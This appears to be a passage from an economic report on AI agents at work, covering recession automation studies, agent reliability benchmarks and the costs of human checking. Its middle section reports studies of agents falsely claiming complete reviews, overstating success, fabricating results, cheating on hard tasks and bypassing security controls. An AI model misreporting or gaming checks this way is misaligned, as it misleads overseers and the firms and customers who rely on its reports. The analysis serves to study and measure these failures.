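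Rabensteiner and Guschanski tested whether routine jobs disappeared faster where a recession was worse, which neither comparison does. They used survey data on more than 1.5 million workers in 15 Western European countries. They measured how severe the Great Recession was in each industry by the change in its value added between 2007 and 2009, then compared hard-hit industries with lightly hit ones.

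Routine jobs were declining across Western Europe throughout this period. But relative to other jobs in the same industry, annual growth in routine employment was about two percentage points higher in hard-hit industries than in lightly hit ones. The two groups of industries had followed similar paths before the recession. To check that some local event wasn't behind the result, Rabensteiner and Guschanski also predicted the damage to each European industry from what happened to the same industry in the United States, and the effect became larger.

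Investment also fell. By 2010, growth in the stock of buildings, machines and other capital was about three percentage points lower in hard-hit industries, and it remained lower until 2013. Growth in computer equipment also seems to have been lower, but those results are much less certain. Workers in hard-hit industries reported that their tasks were less standardised, and in one of two estimates they used computers less. If the recession had led firms to automate, investment and computer use should have risen.

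### How fast technology spreads in a slump

The most direct way to test the pit-stop argument is to count the firms that adopt a technology each year. Anzoategui, Comin and colleagues did this in *Endogenous Technology Adoption and R&D as Sources of Business Cycle Persistence* (2019). They covered 26 production technologies, 21 in Britain and five in the United States, ranging from tunnel kilns and shuttleless looms to CT scanners and computer-aided design. The technologies spread at various times between 1947 and 2003.

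New technologies usually spread quickly at first and more slowly later, so a simple count would confuse the age of a technology with the state of the economy. Anzoategui and colleagues start from the ratio of adopters to non-adopters:

r = m / (1 − m)

where m is the share of potential users that have adopted the technology. They measure speed as the yearly change in the logarithm of r, and then remove the usual slowing with age. What remains rises and falls with the economy. When output is 1% below its trend, r grows about 3.7 percentage points more slowly that year.

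Suppose 20% of firms use a technology, and 25% would use it a year later if output were on trend. If output is 3% below trend, the share reaches only about 23%. Adoption still grows, but about two of every hundred firms have put off adopting the technology.

There is less evidence on the Great Recession itself. Anzoategui and colleagues use British figures on broadband access, buying online and selling online. The average speed at which these technologies spread fell by 75% in 2008–2009, then recovered to about 10% below average. In the United States, the fees firms paid to license new technology also fell.

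Anzoategui and colleagues then built a model of the US economy in which firms spend money on inventing technologies and on adopting them. In the model, the drop in adoption explains much of the slowdown in productivity during and after the Great Recession. They don't expect every recession to do such lasting damage. After the recession of 1981–82, output recovered quickly with help from government spending and monetary policy, and productivity suffered no tangible harm.

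Most of the 26 technologies were heavy equipment. An oxygen furnace takes a lot of money to install, but a firm can rent an agent by the month and cancel if sales fall further. Tight credit and uncertainty should therefore hold agents back less than they held back furnaces. But the difference may be small, because in the British figures buying and selling online spread much more slowly in the slump even though it needed little equipment.

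### Why the findings conflict

Distinguishing layoffs from adoption resolves part of the conflict. A recession can lead firms to dismiss workers whom existing technology had already made unnecessary, while also making firms slower to buy new technology. Graetz and Michaels report in a footnote that the use of computer and communications equipment grows more slowly during recessions, in the United States and elsewhere, and that this pattern did not change after 1985. Their finding is evidence against a general rush to install computers during recessions.

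It is still consistent with Hershbein and Kahn, who found that firms in hard-hit US areas took up computers faster than firms elsewhere. That could happen even if firms everywhere were buying fewer computers than usual.

But European firms in hard-hit industries invested less than firms in other industries, so the difference between the two sides of the Atlantic seems real. Labour law is the leading explanation. The pit-stop argument depends on dismissals being cheaper in a recession. In much of Europe, notice periods, severance pay and collective agreements keep the cost high even then, so a firm gains less by waiting for a recession to reorganise.

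Rabensteiner and Guschanski tested this using an index of labour-market freedom that runs from 0 to 100. Scores in their sample ranged from 41.5 in Portugal, the most regulated labour market, to 99.9 in Denmark, the least regulated. The recession reduced routine employment more in countries with looser rules. They regard the United States as more flexible than every country in the sample except Denmark, so the result is consistent with a larger effect there. But they didn't include US workers in the comparison, and countries with loose labour laws differ from the rest in other ways.

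The slow US recoveries may also have causes unrelated to machines. Graetz and Michaels mention longer unemployment benefits, which can make people less willing to take low-paid jobs, and weaker unions, which may make it easier for firms to replace staff in a recession. The weakening of unions would also help explain why routine jobs came back after the US recessions of the 1970s but not after those since 1990.

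All these studies use data that end before the pandemic recession of 2020. That recession would also be hard to interpret, because firms had a medical reason to replace face-to-face work with machines, and many then struggled to hire when demand returned. Either could have led a firm to automate even if its sales had not fallen.

The US pattern is a reason to expect that, where employment protection is weak, firms will cut routine jobs in the next recession. It is a weaker reason to expect them to start using AI agents then. Firms that already use agents alongside their staff are the most likely to cut jobs, because they have already paid for the reorganisation and would only need to lay people off.

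### Automating sooner and accepting more errors

Even if a downturn brings automation forward, firms may be adopting agents that were already worth using. In the earlier cost comparison, an agent with a 25% error rate costs $20 per task, including all losses, compared with $24 for a person. Suppose reorganising the work costs $5 per task in normal times and $3 in a slump, when spread over all the tasks the agent will do. The agent saves $4 per task before that cost, so the firm keeps the person in normal times and switches to the agent in the slump.

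The slump raises the highest error rate this firm will accept from about 23% to 27%. Even if reorganising cost nothing, the limit would rise only to 32%, the break-even rate in the original comparison. So however much a slump lowers the cost of reorganising, a firm that counts every loss never ends up with an agent that costs more than the person.

A downturn could push the limit past 32% if it made firms care less about losses that arrive later. If a firm counts those later losses at half their value, L falls from $200 to $100 in its calculation, and the highest acceptable error rate becomes

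p* = (20 + 2 − 1 − 5) / (16 + 20) = 16/36, or about 44%

The effect depends on how heavily the firm discounts later losses and on how much of them it bears.

| Value the firm puts on $1 of later losses | Highest acceptable error rate if it bears every loss | Highest acceptable error rate if it bears a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 32% | 58% |
| $0.90 | 34% | 60% |
| $0.75 | 37% | 63% |
| $0.50 | 44% | 69% with checking, 78% without |

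At 50 cents, even a firm that bears every loss would use the agent with the 40% error rate.

The firm that bears only a quarter of the losses would also stop checking. It would value a missed error at $25 instead of $50, only $5 more than it costs to redo the work. A $5 check could then save it at most $4 per task, even if the agent got everything wrong. Firms that bear every loss would still check, but only agents with error rates above about 8%, compared with 3.5% when they counted later losses in full.

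Ordinary borrowing costs don't justify such a heavy discount. At an interest rate of 10%, a loss that arrives in a year is worth 91 cents on the dollar today, which barely changes the limit. Even at 15%, the loss would have to be almost five years away to be worth only half.

The danger of bankruptcy could justify giving less weight to later losses from an unreliable AI agent. If a firm has an even chance of closing before the losses arrive, its owners can expect to pay only half of them, leaving the rest to customers or creditors. A manager who expects to lose the job unless costs fall this quarter is in a similar position. The level of reliability a firm requires before using an agent is therefore most likely to fall in firms that are close to failing. A firm with healthy reserves can go through the same recession without changing how it values later losses.

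A recession also makes people cheaper to employ, which reduces the pressure to automate. If the wage and the cost of redoing a task both fall from $20 to $18, the agent's highest acceptable error rate drops from 32% to 29%. If the firm can also hire more careful people, who make errors on 1% of tasks instead of 2%, it drops to about 26%. The job advertisements Hershbein and Kahn studied suggest that employers in hard-hit areas did try to hire more skilled staff. But the lower wage only partly offsets the effect of heavily discounting later losses. With an $18 wage, the usual 2% human error rate and later losses counted at half, the limit is still about 41%.

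None of these studies tests whether downturns make firms accept less reliable machines. Jaimovich and Siu counted jobs, Graetz and Michaels measured hours and output, and Anzoategui and colleagues counted adopters. Hershbein and Kahn's data on skills come closest to a measure of quality, but they describe the workers firms wanted to hire, not the machines they bought. None of these researchers recorded how often machines failed or how much failure firms would have tolerated.

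A direct test would need firms that use similar agents for similar work and record their errors. Researchers could then compare firms whose sales had dropped with those whose sales had held steady. If short horizons matter, the struggling firms should keep agents with higher error rates and check them less, and the difference should be largest for work where mistakes take a long time to discover. If the struggling firms only adopted the same agents earlier, the downturn would have sped up adoption without lowering the reliability they require.

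## How often agents fail and misreport, and who knows it

The agents in the running example fail on 20% to 40% of tasks, which is realistic. In several tests published in the second half of 2026, leading models failed in 30% to 56% of attempts at work such as processing refunds and completing audit papers. Agents also often described unfinished work as finished. Developers have publicly acknowledged this misreporting, so a firm can know that agents misreport without knowing how often its own agent does.

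### Accuracy has improved faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. In GAIA, an agent answers research questions by browsing the web and reading files. In τ-bench, it works for an airline, changing bookings and issuing refunds for simulated customers. They ran every task five times, then again with reworded instructions, rearranged data and tools that sometimes failed. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

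Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows accuracy ranging from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87 on a 0-to-1 scale.

| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent | Most reliable agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% | 74.6% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
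| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| How well confidence separates successes from failures (0.5 is chance) | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.75 |

Overall reliability is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Even the least accurate agent scored 0.92 for robustness, so better agents had little room to raise the average through that component. Comparing the two ranges therefore exaggerates how far reliability has lagged.

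The separate scores are better evidence. The most accurate agent is only slightly more consistent than the least accurate one. The most accurate agent was also more confident about a task it got right than one it got wrong only 54% of the time, when chance would give 50%, so its confidence would hardly help a firm decide which output to check.

Progress also depended on the kind of work. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. In Princeton's separate results, GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 for consistency on one set of tasks and 0.61 on the other, so a firm can't assume an agent will be as consistent in a new job as in its last one.

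The newest models broke the airline's rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. When agents did break a rule, they most often charged or refunded the wrong amount.

Figures from the first version of this research understate how consistent agents are, because a mistake in the formula gave a score of zero to any task on which an agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. Rabanser and colleagues have corrected the formula and closed several loopholes that let agents find the answers to GAIA questions. The corrected results still cover only two kinds of work, and the τ-bench figures come from 26 tasks.

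### How the newest models do when they repeat a task

Other researchers have since measured whether newer, much stronger models succeed every time. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 tasks from retail, travel, car insurance and internal support desks, and ran each task 20 times. An agent passed only if it made every required change to the company's records and no others.

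*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) had agents complete papers that junior auditors normally prepare, using the files of six invented companies, and ran each task eight times. *OpenGameEval* (2026) tested agents on programming inside a video-game engine.

| Test | Model | Success rate on a single try | Tasks it got right on every try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, business tasks | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% (20 tries) |
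| Li and colleagues, business tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% (20 tries) |
| Huang, Babu and colleagues, audit papers | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% (8 tries) |
| Huang, Babu and colleagues, audit papers | GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% (8 tries) |
| *OpenGameEval*, game programming | Claude Fable 5 | 65.5% | 48.8% (5 tries) |

These drops would be far worse if the agents were equally likely to fail on every task. An agent with a 66.5% chance of success on each business task would get all 20 tries right on only about three tasks in 10,000. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on all 20 tries for nearly half the tasks, so it can do many of them dependably.

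A smaller model in the same test, Qwen3.8-27B, came much closer to failing at random. It succeeded on 51.7% of single tries, not far behind Claude Opus 5. But it got only 10.9% of tasks right every time, and 89.4% right at least once. Its success on the roughly 78% of tasks in between was partly luck. As the earlier cost comparison showed, a firm saves much more if it can recognise the tasks an agent will fail on and give them to a person. Claude Opus 5 offers more chance of making that saving because its failures are less random, but only if the firm can tell which tasks it will fail on. Researchers can find out by running the same task 20 times, but real customers keep bringing new tasks.

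*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) found much better consistency in long sequences of requests to other software. Leading models' success rates fell by only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points when they had to complete a task five times in a row instead of once, and the best model did so on 86.1% of tasks. The rate for GPT-5.4-mini, a cheaper model, fell by 26.3 points. A firm that chooses a smaller model to save money may therefore lose more reliability than it would expect from average scores.

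Some users can let an agent try a task several times and keep the best result. On the programming tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 15 tasks on all five tries, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved nine. But Claude Opus 5.5 solved 47 tasks at least once, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 would therefore suit a programmer who can test several versions, while GPT-6 Astra would suit one who needs the first version to work. A firm can't choose among several attempts when the agent's task is to issue a refund.

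A single demonstration shows little about which tasks an agent does reliably. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reran 50 tasks and found that results varied between runs on 18% of them for the most consistent model and 46% for the least consistent, Anthropic's Sonnet. In a larger set of 87 tasks, Sonnet passed 24 at least once but only 12 every time.

Some of these tests are strict. Huang, Babu and colleagues fail an audit paper if it misses even one of about ten checks, so some of the failures are small slips that a supervisor could fix quickly. But they warn that a passing paper may still contain errors the checks didn't cover, and conclude that experts still need to review the work.

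Failures can also be hard to see. Li and colleagues found that many failed runs ended normally, after the agent had made changes that the software accepted as valid. Suppose an agent refunds the wrong item and closes the conversation. The software would record a successful refund, and a manager watching for error messages would see nothing wrong.

### Unfinished reviews reported as finished

Smyth and colleagues tested how honestly agents describe incomplete work. They gave 12 models five jobs that involved reviewing a set of files, such as checking a billing service for security flaws or planning a software team's next few weeks of work. The files for each job were short enough for every model to process all of them at once. The instructions didn't encourage cheating, and asked the agent to explain what its review had covered.

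The logs of 1,140 runs showed which files each agent had opened, and an AI model compared them with the agent's final account.

| What happened | Runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read something from every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| It missed files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% |
| It missed files and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| It missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

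Agents left files unread in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those incomplete runs their reports were misleading. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna. Within each company's model family, more capable models were no more honest about incomplete work.

Skipping a file can be sensible. A programmer looking for one kind of fault might search for a few telling words and open only the files that contain them. Reviewers in audit firms also use their judgement about what to examine, according to Huang, Babu and colleagues. But auditors write down what they examined, so anyone relying on their work knows what they left out.

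Smyth and colleagues made similar allowances. They counted a file as read if the agent saw even one line unique to it, including through a search, and they treated an agent as honest if it skipped files but said so. The objection is stronger for agents that didn't mention the files they had skipped, since they may have judged those files irrelevant. But the instructions had asked what the review covered, and even without counting those cases, agents explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of incomplete runs.

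Agents also missed defects because they left files unread. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in each collection. Agents reported 83.2% of them when they had read all the relevant lines, but only 1.8% when they hadn't. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

The false claim didn't cause the extra misses. Agents that admitted their reviews were incomplete missed even more, 76.8%. But those agents' users knew to look again, while a user who believed a false claim might have approved the work.

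Requiring agents to divide the job among several helpers led them to read more files, but it didn't make them reliably honest about the files they still missed. When a review was incomplete, 83% to 100% of the agents' accounts of it were misleading, depending on the model.

The 80.4% figure is most relevant to long, tedious reviews, which are also the jobs a manager would most like to hand over. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and scattered the evidence across files, partly because simpler jobs didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the figure doesn't apply to agents' work in general.

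### Why estimates of misreporting range from 2% to 80%

Misreporting looks less common in ordinary work. Yang and colleagues found a false or unsupported claim in 37% of reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between programmers and coding agents. They counted a report if it had even one such claim, however minor.

They also studied 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after a user challenged them. In 69.3%, the agent had overstated its success, for example by saying that a feature worked without evidence in its records. Many of these agents had made real changes and passed some tests, which would have made the overstatement harder to spot.

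An August 2026 analysis of 8,600 coding sessions, partly from the same collection, found severe overselling in only 1.8%. A misleading claim counted as severe if it had serious consequences, as when it hid that untested code had gone into a live product, or if it was flagrant, such as a report of invented test results.

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts about agents and found descriptions of 6,623 failures. In 17.3% of these, the agent had misrepresented something, such as its actions, its tools or the state of the user's files. People post only about failures they noticed and cared enough to describe, so this figure can't show how often agents misreport.

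| Source | What the researchers counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading accounts of an incomplete review | 774 incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
| Smyth and colleagues | The same accounts | All 1,140 reviews | 54.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with at least one false or unsupported claim | 435 reports on real work | 37.2% |
| Mittal and colleagues | Misrepresentation of any kind | 6,623 failures described on Reddit | 17.3% |
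| August 2026 analysis | Severe overselling | 8,600 coding sessions | 1.8% |

These figures count different things, so they don't conflict. If the rates from Yang and colleagues and the August analysis both held for the same 1,000 coding sessions, with one report per session, about 372 reports would contain a false or unsupported claim and 18 sessions would contain severe overselling. Roughly one in twenty misleading reports would be severe. The real ratio may differ, because the two groups used different samples and methods.

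A firm needs both kinds of figure. The 37% indicates how often a checker who trusts an agent's summary will believe something that isn't established. The 1.8% is closer to the rate of claims that could do serious damage. At that rate, a firm running 1,000 such sessions a week could expect about 18 severe cases.

Nearly all this evidence comes from software and file review, where agents leave detailed records that researchers can compare with what the agents claimed. An agent that negotiates with a supplier by phone might misreport more or less often, and a firm would find it harder to detect when it did.

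### Why a hidden error costs more than a visible one

Misreporting lowers the share of errors that checkers catch. The original cost comparison set that share at 80%. Suppose instead, using invented figures, that a checker catches 95% of the errors an agent admits but only 45% of those it hides.

With a $20 cost to redo the work and a $200 loss from a missed error, the expected cost of each error is

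admitted: 0.95 × $20 + 0.05 × $200 = $29

hidden: 0.45 × $20 + 0.55 × $200 = $119

Ten extra admitted errors would therefore cost $290, while ten extra hidden errors would cost $1,190. An agent that hides more of its errors can make fewer in total before it costs more than a person.

| Share of its errors the agent hides | Share that checking catches | Highest acceptable error rate |
|---|---|---|
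| None | 95% | 62% |
| 30% | 80% | 32% |
| 80% | 55% | 18% |
| All | 45% | 15% |

An agent that reports its failures can be worth more than one that fails less often but doesn't report them. If an agent fails on 30% of tasks and reports every failure, it costs $14.70 per task. An agent that fails on only 20% but reports none of its failures costs $29.80, which is more than the $24 cost of a person.

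The checker could ignore the agent's summary and read the record of its actions instead. If this caught 95% of all errors but raised the cost of checking from $5 to $12, the highest acceptable error rate would be 38%, even for an agent that hid all its errors. A firm that knows its agent misreports can therefore limit the damage by spending more to check each task.

A firm that avoids most of the losses from an agent's errors may respond to misreporting by checking less. Suppose an agent fails on 20% of tasks and each missed error costs the firm $50, a quarter of the total loss.

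| | Agent admits every error | Agent hides every error |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's cost per task with checking | $10.30 | $13.30 |
| Firm's cost per task without checking | $11 | $11 |
| Cheaper choice for the firm | Check | Don't check |
| Resulting cost to everyone, including the firm | $11.80 | $41 |

In both cases, the agent costs the firm less than the $21 it would spend on a person. But when the agent hides its errors, a $5 check finds too few to pay for itself, so the firm drops it. The cost to everyone then more than triples, even though the agent fails just as often. The example assumes nobody acts on an agent's admissions unless the firm pays for checking. If customers or staff see the admissions anyway, honesty is worth even more.

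The size of this effect in real offices is unknown. Smyth and colleagues measured the defects that agents missed, but not the ones that people missed after reading the agents' accounts. Yang and colleagues studied many false claims that users had challenged, so people catch some of them. Researchers could test this by giving people the same flawed work with either an honest or a misleading summary and comparing how many errors they find.

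### What developers have disclosed

Developers know that their agents misreport. Smyth and colleagues cite several system cards, which are companies' reports on how they tested a new model. Anthropic scores its Claude 5 models on "false completion claims", and acknowledges in the Claude Opus 5 card that the model can pass on claims from its helpers without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviour found in coding work.

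Newer models still have this problem. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests the new models left out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. The company said extra instructions in its coding agent substantially reduced these omissions. A firm that uses the same model with different software may not get that benefit.

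METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, also found agents that fabricated accomplishments or presented them misleadingly, according to Smyth and colleagues. They say METR's 2026 report found more cheating on the hardest tasks. If agents also report less honestly as tasks get harder, their reports will be least trustworthy on the tasks they are most likely to fail.

Training may help explain this. A long or tedious task takes much more effort to do than an easy one, but claiming success is about as easy for both, and a grader who sees only the final account may reward a false claim as much as a true one. OpenAI blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. It reported reducing such claims by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change,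 still gave misleading accounts of 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in the tests by Smyth and colleagues. Those tests didn't compare the models with versions trained without the change, so they don't show whether it helped.

### What firms can know about their own agents

Buyers can't work out an error rate for their own work from general warnings. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no formal tests and relied partly on user feedback, but Mittal and colleagues found reasons to doubt that such feedback is complete.

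Researchers asked 73 experienced users to recall a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 described a specific failure of the kind the researchers were studying. Participants recognised many more when they were shown written examples. Of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. A manager who asks staff whether the agent has caused any trouble may therefore hear about only a fraction of its failures.

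The users also judged the most serious kinds of failure to be the hardest to notice. These included agents getting around security controls and agents falsely claiming to have done something. This may be partly because a failure seems more serious when it is hard to notice.

People who had experienced a particular failure rated it less serious than those who hadn't, and were more willing to keep delegating. This could be reasonable, because many had learned to review the agent's changes or give it clearer instructions. It could also be because the researchers recruited frequent users, so anyone who had given up on agents after a bad failure was unlikely to be included. In either case, the people who know most about an agent's failures may not push hardest to restrict it.

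Firms can find out more if they keep records of what their agents do. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in an agent's report with the record. On 419 real reports, it scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising honest and misleading reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The detector has been tried only on coding work, and it can't check a claim if the record doesn't contain the evidence. But before reducing human checking, a software firm with good records could use a similar tool to estimate how often its agent misreports.

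## What it costs to oversee agents

In the running example, a firm pays $5 to check an agent's output and $20 to redo the work if the check finds an error. Real firms also have to pay to keep their checkers attentive and to keep people skilled enough to recognise an error and take over. Researchers have measured the costs of checking and correcting in a few settings, mostly in software, but most of what they know about the other two costs comes from economic models.

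### When checking pays

A firm pays for a check on every task, but it gains only when the agent has made an error and the checker catches it. The firm then spends r on redoing the work instead of losing L. Checking therefore pays only if

v < pd(L − r)

where v is the cost of the check, p is the agent's error rate and d is the share of errors that checking catches. This is why the lowest error rate worth checking in the original comparison was about 3.5% for a firm that bears every loss, which saves $180 per catch, but about 21% for one that bears a quarter, which saves only $30.

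An agent with a 15% error rate falls between these limits.

| Cost per task, agent with a 15% error rate | With checking | Without checking |
|---|---|---|
| To a firm that bears a quarter of each loss | $9.90 | $8.50 |
| To everyone, including the firm | $14.40 | $31 |

The firm skips the check to save $1.40, which raises the total cost to everyone by $16.60. With a person doing the job, the total would have been $24, so this agent is a good replacement only if its work is checked. The same is true of any agent with an error rate between about 11.5% and 21%. Between 3.5% and 11.5%, the firm still skips checks that would lower the total cost, but even the unchecked agent costs less than the person.

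As agents improve, a firm has to bear more of the loss before it will keep checking them.

| Agent's error rate | Smallest share of the loss at which the firm checks |
|---|---|
| 30% | 20% |
| 15% | 31% |
| 5% | 73% |
| 3.5% | 99% |

Firms also check less when checks are more expensive. If attention and training raised the cost of a check from $5 to $8, the firm that bears every loss would stop checking at error rates below 5.6%, and the firm that bears a quarter of each loss would stop below 33%.

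### What checking and correcting cost in practice

When a programmer challenges a false report from a coding agent, sorting it out takes an average of 4.3 more messages from the programmer and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time, according to Yang and colleagues. The medians are lower, at three messages and 5.57 minutes, but the slowest tenth of cases take more than 32 minutes. These times understate the cost to the firm because they leave out the programmer's reading and thinking between messages. But they also include finishing work that the agent had left undone, which someone would have had to do anyway. Four of the seven researchers work at Microsoft, which sells coding agents.

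Reviewing an agent's code also seems to take more discussion than reviewing a person's. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Rounds vary widely in length, so this figure can't be converted directly into a wage cost.

People may also misjudge how much time they spend on oversight. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) describes a METR experiment in which experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. They took 19% longer, and still believed afterwards that the tools had saved them time. Today's tools are much better than the ones METR tested, but a firm that relies on its staff's impressions could still misjudge the cost of checking.

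Few measurements come from outside software. Huang and colleagues applied their delegation model to one clinician who read 38 sets of chest X-rays with and without AI. They estimate that checking the AI's reading took 62% as long as reading the X-rays unaided and caught only 9% of the AI's errors. At those rates, a check in the running example would cost about $12.40 and would be worth its cost only if the agent failed on at least 74% of tasks. But the 9% is very uncertain because it depends on a single case. The AI alone was fully correct on 14 cases, and the clinician with AI was fully correct on 15. Huang and colleagues present this analysis as a demonstration of how to apply their model.

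A larger study also found little benefit from adding a reviewer. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes research in which Alex Moehring and others studied hundreds of radiologists. The radiologists did about as well with an AI tool as without it, although the tool alone outperformed roughly three quarters of them. They gave the AI's reading too little weight and forgot that it was often based on the same information as their own.

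Surveys of office workers mostly ask how they use AI, not how much time they spend checking its work, and several are run by companies that sell software. Qi and Wang cite a survey by WalkMe, which sells software that helps employees use other programs. In that survey, 54% of workers said they had bypassed AI tools and done a task by hand in the previous month. Some may have done so because checking the AI's work was too much trouble, but the figure doesn't show how many.

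### What happens when agents produce more than people can review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to software, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes into the product. The company reached the goal after ten months, by which time AI was writing about 90% of the changes.

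Each reviewer's workload doubled too. Within months of the announcement, automated tools reviewed more changes than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet developers didn't have to undo or repair a larger share of changes. The automated reviewers may have caught what people missed, or the earlier human reviews may have caught less than the company assumed. Some errors may also not have been found yet. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. It gave staff unlimited use of AI tools, so He and colleagues regard its gains as an upper bound.

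Two studies of public software projects disagree about whether people are giving up on reviewing code changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 AI organisations. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI, and the median rate for AI-written changes was 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the analysis by contributor removed this gap, but the review rate was below 30% for a heavily automated group that the paper calls "fleet operators".

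*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), by contrast, found that among projects that received changes from agents, the share accepting all of them without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. This counts against the idea that firms and programmers stop checking as they get used to agents. But a review rate doesn't measure how many errors reviewers caught. At He and colleagues' company, an approval without comment would still count as a review.

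### Paying people to stay alert

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, argue that paying people to check an agent's work carefully becomes more expensive as the agent improves. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. If the agent is usually right, a checker who approves everything will usually be right too, so a reward for good results gives the checker little reason to look closely.

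Suppose careful checking takes $2 worth of effort per task and catches 80% of errors, while careless checking catches none. If 5% of tasks contain errors, careful checking changes the result on only 4% of tasks. The checker's reward for a good result must therefore be at least $2/0.04, or $50, to make careful checking worth the effort.

| Agent's error rate | Reward needed | Average pay per task, if the firm rewards each caught error | Average pay per task, if the firm rewards each correct result |
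|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $12.50 | $2 | $12 |
| 5% | $50 | $2 | $49.50 |
| 1% | $250 | $2 | $249.50 |

The reward grows in both cases, but the firm's total bill rises sharply only when it pays for correct results, because it then also pays for every task the agent got right without help. If that pay were the only cost of checking, even a firm that bears every loss would stop checking once the error rate fell below about 13%, instead of 3.5%. Rewarding caught errors keeps the average pay at $2 per task, but at a 1% error rate the checker would have to check 125 tasks, on average, for each $250 payment. The firm would also need to verify every claimed catch, since checkers would profit from reporting errors that weren't there.

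According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, firms facing this problem may rationally delay using advanced AI, choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, or rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures. The first two responses fit the view that firms hold agents back, and the third fits the opposing view. The paradox implies that good oversight will be expensive, but not which of these responses firms will choose.

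Firms can reduce the cost of oversight if they can tell where the agent is likely to fail. Suppose an agent gets 5% of its tasks wrong, and all of those errors fall within a recognisable fifth of the tasks. Its error rate on that fifth is 25%, so a $10 reward for each correct result is enough. The firm pays the reward only on those tasks, which brings the average across all tasks to $1.90 instead of $49.50.

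### Planting errors to keep checkers attentive

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version of the problem and propose a solution in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. They show that if pay rises linearly with the number of correct results, it must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the error rate. For more complicated schemes based on correct results, the minimum pay grows with the logarithm of 1/p. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p grows a hundredfold but its logarithm only triples.

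The proof for complicated schemes assumes that one payment rule has to work at every error rate. A firm that adjusts its rule to the error rate can pay less. At a 1% error rate, it could pay about $442 for each batch of 100 tasks with no errors. An attentive checker would earn this on 82% of batches and a careless one on 37%, a large enough difference to make attention worthwhile. The average cost is $3.62 per task, far below $249.50. However, to apply this rule the firm would have to know whether any of the 100 results was wrong, which is what it hired the checker to find out.

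Yin and colleagues suggest planting errors that the firm already knows about. The firm puts a wrong answer into a random share ρ of tasks and pays a bonus b each time the checker corrects one. For a checker who cares only about average pay, the best level of effort, e, satisfies

ρ × b × q′(e) = c′(e)

where q(e) is the share of errors that effort catches and c(e) is what the effort costs the checker. The agent's own error rate doesn't appear. In the example above, planting errors in 5% of tasks and paying $50 for each one caught would make attention worth its $2 cost, whether the agent failed on 10% of tasks or 0.01%.

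The method works only if checkers can't easily spot the planted errors. Yin and colleagues recommend reusing the AI's real past mistakes or altering its output to create similar ones. Even an obvious planted error may work if the checker has to read the whole document to find it.

Planted errors would also help a firm measure d, the share of errors its checkers catch. If a firm believes its checkers catch 80% of errors but they find only 50 of 100 planted ones, it can correct its estimate before customers complain. A firm that overestimates d can adopt a bad agent without realising it, so measuring d may be as valuable as the incentive.

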